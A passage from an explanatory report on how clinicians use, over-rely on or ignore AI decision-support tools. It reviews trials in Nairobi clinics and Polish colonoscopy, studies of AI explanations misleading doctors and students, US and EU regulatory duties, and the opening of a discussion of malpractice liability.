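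If the message caused the rise, clinicians may have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Every clinician in that group had first ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have remembered this when looking at a patient's X-ray. Sepsis alerts may also teach clinicians to treat the absence of an alert as mild reassurance, because the alerts stay off when a patient's score is low.

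Doctors should respond differently when an AI withholds its answer than when it rates a condition as unlikely. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have pneumonia. The AI rates pneumonia as likely in 30 patients, 27 of whom have it, and as unlikely in another 30, three of whom have it. It withholds its answer on the remaining 40, 20 of whom have it. A doctor who understands that the AI has withheld its answer should leave her estimate for those 40 at 50%. If she understands only that the AI did not flag pneumonia, she will group them with the 30 unlikely cases. Of those 70 patients, 23 have pneumonia, so her estimate will fall to 33%, and she may not give antibiotics to someone who needs them.

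Another explanation, suggested by Jabbour and colleagues, is that conditions with visible scores come to mind more easily. A high heart failure score could seem to account for a patient's breathlessness, so the doctor stops considering pneumonia, even though many patients have both.

Experience with decision support may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, missed treatment was 2 points higher when scores were withheld than without AI; among the 181 who had not, it was 13 points higher. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so familiarity with such tools may not be the reason.

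The experiment can't show which inference clinicians made, because they gave their estimates only after the message appeared. Asking for estimates before and after the message would help. If the estimate for the withheld condition fell even when no other scores were visible, clinicians must have read the message as evidence against that condition. If it fell only when another condition had a high score, the visible scores would be the more likely cause, and hospitals might do better to hide all three scores.

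## What repeated use does to clinicians' own judgement: Nairobi clinics and Polish colonoscopy

The clinicians in the experiment on withheld scores used the AI for only six cases. Daily use of a tool may also change how a doctor judges patients before she sees its output. She might learn from its corrections, as the GPs may have done when their first estimates moved towards the calculator's, or she might get worse at something the software now does for her. Researchers have looked for both effects in the care of real patients.

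### A check after each step

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's tool, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to read the clinician's notes and look for mistakes.

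In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. The second version, from January 2025, runs whenever the clinician moves on from the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication section of the record. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can keep her decision.

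Penda had considered running the check later, when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. To limit alert fatigue, Penda also stopped the tool from giving red warnings for many minor gaps in the patient's history.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits the tool and says she would have missed the problem "on any other day". The tool clearly mattered for that child, but the story doesn't show whether she would listen as carefully to the next infant without it.

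### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The software also checked the other clinicians' notes without showing them the results, so the researchers knew which warnings they would have received. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (The paper gives a total of 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.)

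A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error in visits from 1 March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. The first two columns are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

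| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 4% |

The graders saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. This is especially so for the history, where a question the clinician asked but didn't write down would look like an omission. The graders also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error, though random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

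Patients did not clearly benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of care. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

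OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician graders and took part in the analysis and reporting. All but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded grading offer some protection against bias, but independent confirmation was important.

### Were the clinicians learning?

The researchers tracked two measures of how clinicians responded to the tool. The "left in red" rate is the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning remaining. The "started red" rate is the share of visits in which the tool's first check of some part of the record came back red, before the clinician had seen any advice on that part.

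The started-red rate fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as learning. The comparison group strengthens their case, because the same software checked both groups, so a change in its settings or in the patients should have affected both.

But clinicians may have learned to avoid warnings without improving their medical judgement. A red warning is only a rough sign of a mistake. The graders found errors in 68% of treatment plans with a final red rating and 34% of those with a final green one. For tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits regardless of colour. A clinician who learns to record vital signs because leaving them out triggers a warning may be giving better care or just keeping better records.

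The tool also stayed on throughout. Clinicians may have been more careful because they expected a pop-up, and could have returned to their old habits without the tool. To show a lasting gain in skill, the researchers would have had to switch it off and check the notes again.

### What coaching added

In the first month, clinicians with the tool left warnings unresolved almost as often as the other group would have, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and praised those who used it well. It also told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues', which surprised many of them. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%.

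The reductions in history, diagnostic and treatment errors also grew after the first month. Coaching may have caused this, but Penda had also fixed a fault that made the tool respond slowly, and clinicians had become more used to the tool. A trial that gave every clinician the tool but coached only half could isolate the effect of coaching.

This form of audit and feedback measured whether clinicians' decisions agreed with the tool, not whether they were right. One clinician complained that the tool gave red warnings for injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician who rightly kept the injection would get a worse score than one who dropped it because of the warning. Feedback of this kind can reduce under-reliance while encouraging over-reliance.

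Not all clinicians responded. Those with the fewest unresolved warnings (the 10th percentile) went from leaving warnings unresolved in 20% of visits to leaving none. Those with the most (the 90th percentile) got worse again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were generally disengaged. That seems likely for some, but the rate is the same whether a clinician ignores warnings or reads them and disagrees.

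### The randomized trial that followed

A team mostly from outside Penda then tested the tool's effect on patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a 2025 trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no role in the trial.

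Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups had a different mix of clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

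The trial did support the earlier finding of better notes. Physicians more often rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as better decision-making, which slightly overstates what ratings of written records can show.

Under-reliance was still common. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%. The physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Penda added no incentives to use the tool during this trial, so these figures may be closer to what a clinic would see without intensive coaching.

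The trial did not measure learning as an outcome, but its data might help to show whether officers had learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably just lost access to the tool. If they had learned from it, their notes should have been better than those of control officers who had never had it. That learning would also have improved the control group's results, making the tool look less useful in the trial.

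### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for cancer and for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Across 20 randomized trials, it raised the detection rate by an average of 8 percentage points.

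In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how unaided detection changed after four Polish centres introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

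| | Before AI | After AI arrived, switched off | After AI arrived, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With an adenoma or cancer found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. The doctors may have lost vigilance rather than ability, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. A loss of vigilance might be easier to reverse, though it is no better for the patient.

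It is far from certain that the AI caused the fall. Detection with the AI on was also lower than before its introduction, though not statistically significantly. If the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. They may have become less attentive even with its help, but fewer adenomas among the later patients would also explain the lower rates with and without AI.

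The mix of patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the adjustment used only two age groups, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

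The fall was also uneven. Unaided detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that could be due to chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so the result may depend heavily on a few individuals. The centres with the highest initial rates also saw the largest falls, so some of the drop could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high rates to fall back by themselves.

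### The replies, and what has followed

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Replies in the journal focused more on what hospitals should do about the risk. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill. With the AI detecting growths, doctors could concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. This argument would be more convincing if detection with the AI had risen above its original level. The letter also recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance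 with and without it.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the AI's markings instead of growths, and that trainees may never learn to search for growths themselves. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the Polish comparison. The closest evidence is a three-year study that put AI in half the examination rooms at a single centre and, unlike the Polish study, found no sign that doctors' detection had declined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary in *Endoscopy*, calls the results "a reassuring signal". But the study was observational, and one centre's results can't rule out a loss of skill elsewhere.

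*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a much larger study, of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at Veterans Health Administration facilities, in which AI increased detection among American endoscopists. The study shows the benefit of having the device, but it was not designed to show how well the same doctors would perform if it failed.

### Before or after the doctor decides

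AI Consult responds only after a clinician has written down her own judgement, and shows a warning where its assessment differs from hers. The colonoscopy AI marks growths while the doctor is still searching. If it marks one before she notices it, she can't tell whether she would have found it herself, so she gets no feedback on her own skill and less practice in searching.

Advice therefore plausibly teaches more when it comes after the doctor's own judgement. These studies don't establish this, because they differed in much more than timing. The Nairobi study followed clinical officers with the tool switched on, while the Polish study followed very experienced specialists with it switched off. Clinicians can also come to depend on advice that comes afterwards, writing careless first drafts and waiting for the software to correct them. The fall in the started-red rate suggests that this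 was not the usual response in Nairobi, at least over 11 weeks.

A better test would vary only when the marker appears. Researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to see a marker immediately, to see one a few seconds later if they have not reacted to the growth, or to see none. After several months, all the endoscopists would work without AI. The researchers would need to ensure that the delay didn't cause doctors to miss growths as the camera moved on, perhaps by starting with recorded examinations.

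### When the record is out of date

If using a tool changes a clinician's skill, calibration feedback can mislead her. Suppose a doctor was right in 85% of cases last year and the tool is right in 80%. Going by that record, and without other information, she should keep her own answer when they disagree. If a year with the tool has lowered her accuracy to 75%, she should now follow the tool, but she would still overrule it if she relied on the old record. If she continues to say she is 85% sure, she is overconfident by 10 points.

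The opposite can happen to a doctor who improves. If her accuracy has risen from 70% to 85%, relying on her old record would lead her to defer to a tool that is now less accurate than she is.

A clinician's recent record is also misleading if she had already seen the tool's advice in those cases, because it then measures how well she and the tool do together. A score for her unaided judgement would also show how well she would cope if the tool broke down. A hospital using software like AI Consult could grade the answers that clinicians enter before any advice appears, but for the colonoscopy system it would need examinations with the AI off.

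To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist's detection rate, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and 820 after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 unaided examinations each after the AI was introduced, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way on an individual's rate. A longer record would give a more precise estimate, but more of it would be out of date. Testing endoscopists at intervals on recorded cases with known answers would be quicker, although recognizing a growth in a recording is only part of finding one in a patient.

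## Opaque tools and the effect of explanations

A doctor with an up-to-date record of her own accuracy can judge how far to trust herself, but when she disagrees with a tool, she also has to judge the tool. She may not know why it gave this output or how accurate it is on patients like this one. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, also distinguish between these two problems and focus on the first.

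Users can know how a tool works without knowing how accurate it is, and vice versa. Anyone can read the weights in Sieck and Arkes's juror equation and see why it predicted a "yes", but the weights don't show how often it would be right about jurors in another country. An image-reading tool may have a published error rate even though nobody can explain why it marked a particular shadow. A published rate may also not hold at a particular hospital. In the comparison of sepsis models, 13% of alerts from the second version of Epic's model were correct at the University of Michigan, compared with 20% at MetroHealth.

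### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz and her co-authors observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a large American hospital. One diagnosed lung cancer, one diagnosed breast cancer, and one estimated children's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain than before.

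Only the lung radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final diagnoses. They used "AI interrogation practices", the study's term for comparing the tool's result with their own and trying to reconcile the two. If the tool marks a spot on a scan, for example, the radiologist looks at the image again, works out what may have triggered the mark, and decides whether to change the diagnosis. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the tool's results or accepted them without much reflection.

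Questioning the tool's output took a lot of effort from people who were already overstretched. Ignoring the output or copying it is quicker, so a busy department may drift into doing one or the other even if nobody there has a strong opinion about AI.

The study describes how people worked, and the departments differed in their tools and tasks as well as their habits, so it can't show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses. Accepting a bone-age estimate without reflection may be sensible if the tool is very accurate. The study does show how much work clinicians can be left with when a tool doesn't explain its output, and developers hope that explanations would reduce that work.

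### Does it matter who the advice comes from?

If doctors dislike advice from a machine they can't question, they are likely to follow it less than the same advice from a colleague. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight cases, using a chest X-ray and a short description for each, and received accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. All the advice came from human experts, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

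The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by label.

Wrong advice was associated with much worse diagnoses, regardless of how it was labeled. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published results, treating the reported differences as percentage points.

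| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with accurate advice | about 91% | about 75% |
| Correct diagnoses with inaccurate advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Wrong on both cases with inaccurate advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right on both cases with inaccurate advice | 28% | 17% |

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong on both cases "susceptible" and suggest that individuals differ widely in susceptibility. Two cases are too few to show that. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each case right, 25% would miss both and 25% would get both right, which is close to what happened. Not every error came from following the advice, because some physicians would have missed a hard finding anyway, and the study had no group without advice for comparison.

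### Pointing at the X-ray

The same group then tested a simple explanation, a mark on the X-ray showing where the suspected condition was. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that the mark improved the performance of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7% (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.4% (p = 0.12). Although the title mentions a benefit only for physicians who are not radiologists, these results don't show that the two groups differed, because the gap between the gains is small and a result can be significant in one group but not the other without a real difference between them. Radiologists also had less room to improve.

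All the advice in that experiment was correct, so anything that made physicians follow it more often, including a mark that merely looked authoritative, would have raised their scores. To show that an explanation helps people judge advice, an experiment has to include some incorrect advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from an ordinary AI model, and others came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

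Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. The loss was therefore about two points smaller with heat maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

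This was a fair test of whether explanations work as intended, because the heat maps could reveal the bias. A model that is really detecting old age may highlight thin bones instead of the lungs, and a clinician who notices this has good reason to disregard its prediction. The interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but the heat maps clearly did not help clinicians avoid most of the harm caused by the bias.

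### Experience as protection

Experienced doctors might be better at spotting a bad explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care physicians with 320 medical students and 623 lay people. The physicians and students diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, while the lay people had the easier task of distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with an explanation, which was a heat map, a set of similar images or a written account from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*).

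Among lay people, written explanations strengthened the AI's influence whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 points with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 points without it. The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient.

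They may have been, but their accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, whereas the lay people started at 70%. About half of them answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and each saw two or three wrong predictions. If their first diagnoses were correct at the same 11.5% rate on those images, the AI could have led them to change only about 20 correct diagnoses in total.

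The comparison with students is fairer because the students did the same task. The researchers counted participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). However, someone who knew too little dermatology to diagnose those images would also count as deferential, even if they ignored the AI completely. It is plausible that experience protects doctors from bad explanations, but this experiment is weaker evidence for that than the headline suggests.

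Zewe reports in a news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger.

Timing seemed to matter even for physicians. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when written explanations came before the physician's own diagnosis rather than after. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is a difference of three or four people. Final accuracy did not depend on the order, although physicians who saw the AI first had to give their final answers with its output hidden.

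### Junior students and wrong explanations

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 exam-style questions with no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation, or a plausible but misleading one. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study*.

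| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the one the misleading text promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by almost the same amount. With misleading explanations, students were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so their confidence no longer helped identify which answers to doubt.

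The difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. Multiplying the last row by the share of wrong answers shows that students chose the promoted wrong answer 20% of the time without an explanation and 64% with a misleading one, a rise of 44 points. Correct explanations raised the choice of the right answer by only 2 points. If students believed whatever they read, the two effects should have been similar. Perhaps the correct explanations did not point as clearly to one option, or were harder to follow. The experiment shows that a misleading explanation can do great harm to a beginner, but it is weaker evidence that a good one can't help.

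A larger study found that the benefits and harms of explanations were closer to equal. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 Chinese medical students choose a drug in 15 written cases. The students divided 100 percentage points among five options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then revised their answers. Half received an explanation with the advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

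Whether such explanations help on average depends on how often the tool is right. If they raise clinicians' accuracy by G when the tool is right and lower it by L when it is wrong, they help when the tool is right more than L / (G + L) of the time. This threshold works like the earlier one for prescribing antibiotics.

Using Khanna and colleagues' figures, the threshold accuracy above which explanations help overall is 4.9/11.2, or 44%. Their tool was right 73% of the time, so explanations produced a net gain of 3.3 points. For the lay people in the dermatology study, written explanations added 4.8 points to the benefit of correct predictions and 6.5 points to the harm of wrong ones. The threshold there was about 58%, and the tool was right 83% of the time.

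Explanations improved average accuracy in both studies. But part of this gain could come from people following a fairly accurate tool more often, which doesn't require them to understand anything. A hospital that wanted more deference could get it more directly by telling clinicians to follow the tool.

Explanations of wrong advice still reduced accuracy when the AI showed its uncertainty. The drop was 6.6 points when the advice listed two drugs with probabilities, compared with 3.1 points when it named a single drug. Khanna and colleagues also report that explanations of wrong advice reduced accuracy by 12.4 points among students who were competent and suitably unsure of themselves. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a subgroup, but it suggests that calibration feedback might not protect clinicians, since a student who knows she might be wrong is also more open to a persuasive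 argument that she is.

### How an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation is evidence that the tool is right only if it would have been less convincing had the tool been wrong. The likelihood ratio used earlier for radiologists can express this:

Likelihood ratio = chance it convinces when the tool is right / chance it convinces when the tool is wrong

If a model produces equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio of a convincing explanation is 1, and reading one should not change anyone's estimate that the answer is right. Suppose a doctor knows that a tool is right 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. After reading a convincing explanation, she should still be 73% sure. If she responds as though the ratio were 2, her odds double to 5.4 to 1 and she becomes 84% sure, without any new evidence.

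Khanna and colleagues argue that once you know a language model's recommendation, its explanation gives you no further information about whether the recommendation is correct, because the model writes the explanation to fit what it has observed and recommended. In their notation, Pr(e | x, θ) = Pr(e | x), where e is the explanation, x is the recommendation and θ is the correct answer. They suggest that a person's explanation can be informative because people tend to hesitate and hedge when they are unsure.

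When the AI explained its advice, students in the study behaved as though its accuracy was 88% in cases where it was right and 79% in cases where it was wrong. Its true accuracy was 73%. Most of this excess trust did not come from the explanations, which added only about 4 points. Since the students trusted the AI less when it was wrong, they had noticed some sign of its errors but did not adjust enough.

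The equation is therefore too strict to describe real readers. A wrong explanation may mention a shadow that isn't on the X-ray or a drug the patient can't take, and a reader who notices will find it less convincing. The ratio thus depends on the reader as well as the text. In the dermatology study of CORA, the tool that showed its sources, physicians saw support for its answer in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and they were wrong, and in 48% of those where it was wrong and they were right. The ratio is about 1.5, so their judgement of the sources was only weakly informative.

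### Can specialists check the reasoning?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the model's diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

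Its detailed results only weakly support that conclusion. When the model was prompted to reason step by step, its advice was also more accurate, with 80% of diagnoses correct compared with 75% for the short answers. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases that every version of the model got right or every version got wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

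Step-by-step reasoning did not make the radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short answer. With a third format, which listed five possible diagnoses and a justification for each, they followed the top suggestion in 80% of such cases. These comparisons are rough because the wrong answers were few and fell on different cases in each format.

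Explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason have also had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations using text and highlighted regions increased clinicians' trust in the tool and confidence in their diagnoses, but did not significantly improve accuracy. A later eye-tracking study of 76 participants, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found higher accuracy with explanations than with predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to experience, which doesn't fit the idea that explanations mainly help clinicians at one level of expertise.

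### What it takes to check an explanation

Accurate statements can still support a wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that their language model rarely described signs of disease that weren't there, but more often pointed to ambiguous signs. For instance, it told lay people that the two halves of a harmless but irregular mole did not match, which is a sign of melanoma. The observation was reasonable, so a reader who checked it against the photograph would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

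In an example from Khanna and colleagues, an AI explains that a raised segment on an electrocardiogram indicates a heart attack. A doctor can confirm that the segment is raised, but inflammation of the sac around the heart can raise it too. She needs to look for something that differs between the two conditions, such as whether the change appears in one region of the heart or almost everywhere. An explanation written to support one diagnosis may not mention this difference.

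To check an explanation, a clinician needs access to the evidence it refers to, enough knowledge to think of other causes, and time to look for them. It also helps if she has already reached her own diagnosis, so she can compare the two. The lung radiologists had all of these, though they had to find the time themselves. A lay person checking an explanation about a mole usually has only a photograph to go on.

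*Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper on transparency, argues for showing clinicians a model's reasoning because this lets them decide whether to keep or change their own judgement, and so improve their practice. That is a good aim, but in these experiments people often changed their judgement without good grounds. Deference can also be reasonable without an explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that whether it is reasonable depends on the quality of the recommendation and the grounds for accepting it, and a good record on similar patients is one such ground.

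### What American rules require

Regulators have mostly responded to opacity by requiring developers to disclose more. The United States exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software, and it must not analyse medical images. The image-analysis tools in these experiments would therefore not qualify, however good their explanations were.

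The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, interprets the exemption and recommends that developers describe the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation in plain language. These descriptions address both why a tool gave its output and how accurate it is. The CORA results suggest that a physician can review the sources a language model displays and still misjudge them, so displaying sources may not make a model well suited to the test of independent review.

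Software for time-critical decisions is subject to the FDA's rules for devices, because the clinician may not have time for an independent review. The 2022 version of the guidance gave sepsis alarms as an example. This reasoning fits the evidence from the lung department, where radiologists barely had time to question the AI.

The FDA had expected exempt software to offer a list of options, but since the 2026 revision it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Spitzer and colleagues' results give little reason to think that a list protects clinicians, since their radiologists were most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it was at the top of one.

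A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers software within certified electronic health record systems. From January 2025 it required the developers of these record systems to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in validation. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut to the certification rules.

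The effect of losing statistics on a tool's accuracy would depend on who reads them. Telling British GPs how accurate a cancer calculator was had little or no effect on how far they followed it, so these statistics may do little for a doctor in the middle of a consultation. They could be much more useful to the hospital staff who choose a tool and set its alert threshold, because those staff have time to consider whether the patients it was tested on resemble their own.

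### The European duty of oversight

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to understand their output and act on it properly. The wording doesn't require a reason for every output, although Khanna and colleagues describe it as a mandate for explanations. The article also requires developers to provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations.

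Article 14 adds a duty of human oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

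These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices and relying on the device rules instead.

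Whenever the duty takes effect, checking that a doctor can override a tool will be easier than checking that she does so in the right cases. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were free to reject every prediction from the biased model, and could see from the heat maps that something was wrong with it. A hospital could similarly test its own oversight by giving clinicians past cases that include some of the tool's known mistakes, then counting how many mistakes they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

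## Liability: how the prospect of a lawsuit bears on following or overriding the tool

A doctor who is free to override a tool may still worry about how doing so would look in court. If she dismisses an AI's warning and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the warning. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which American lay volunteers read invented cases and judged the doctor.

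### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. A court decides whether there was a breach by comparing what the doctor did with the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same situation. The standard doesn't require the doctor to be right, so a radiologist who misses a faint bleed that many good radiologists would also have missed may not be negligent.

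An AI tool could affect whether jurors find that a doctor met the standard of care. They may take a flag on a scan as proof that a bleed was visible, or they may think a careful doctor would have ordered another test after seeing the flag. If most radiologists come to use such a tool, a doctor who works without it could fall below the standard for that reason alone.

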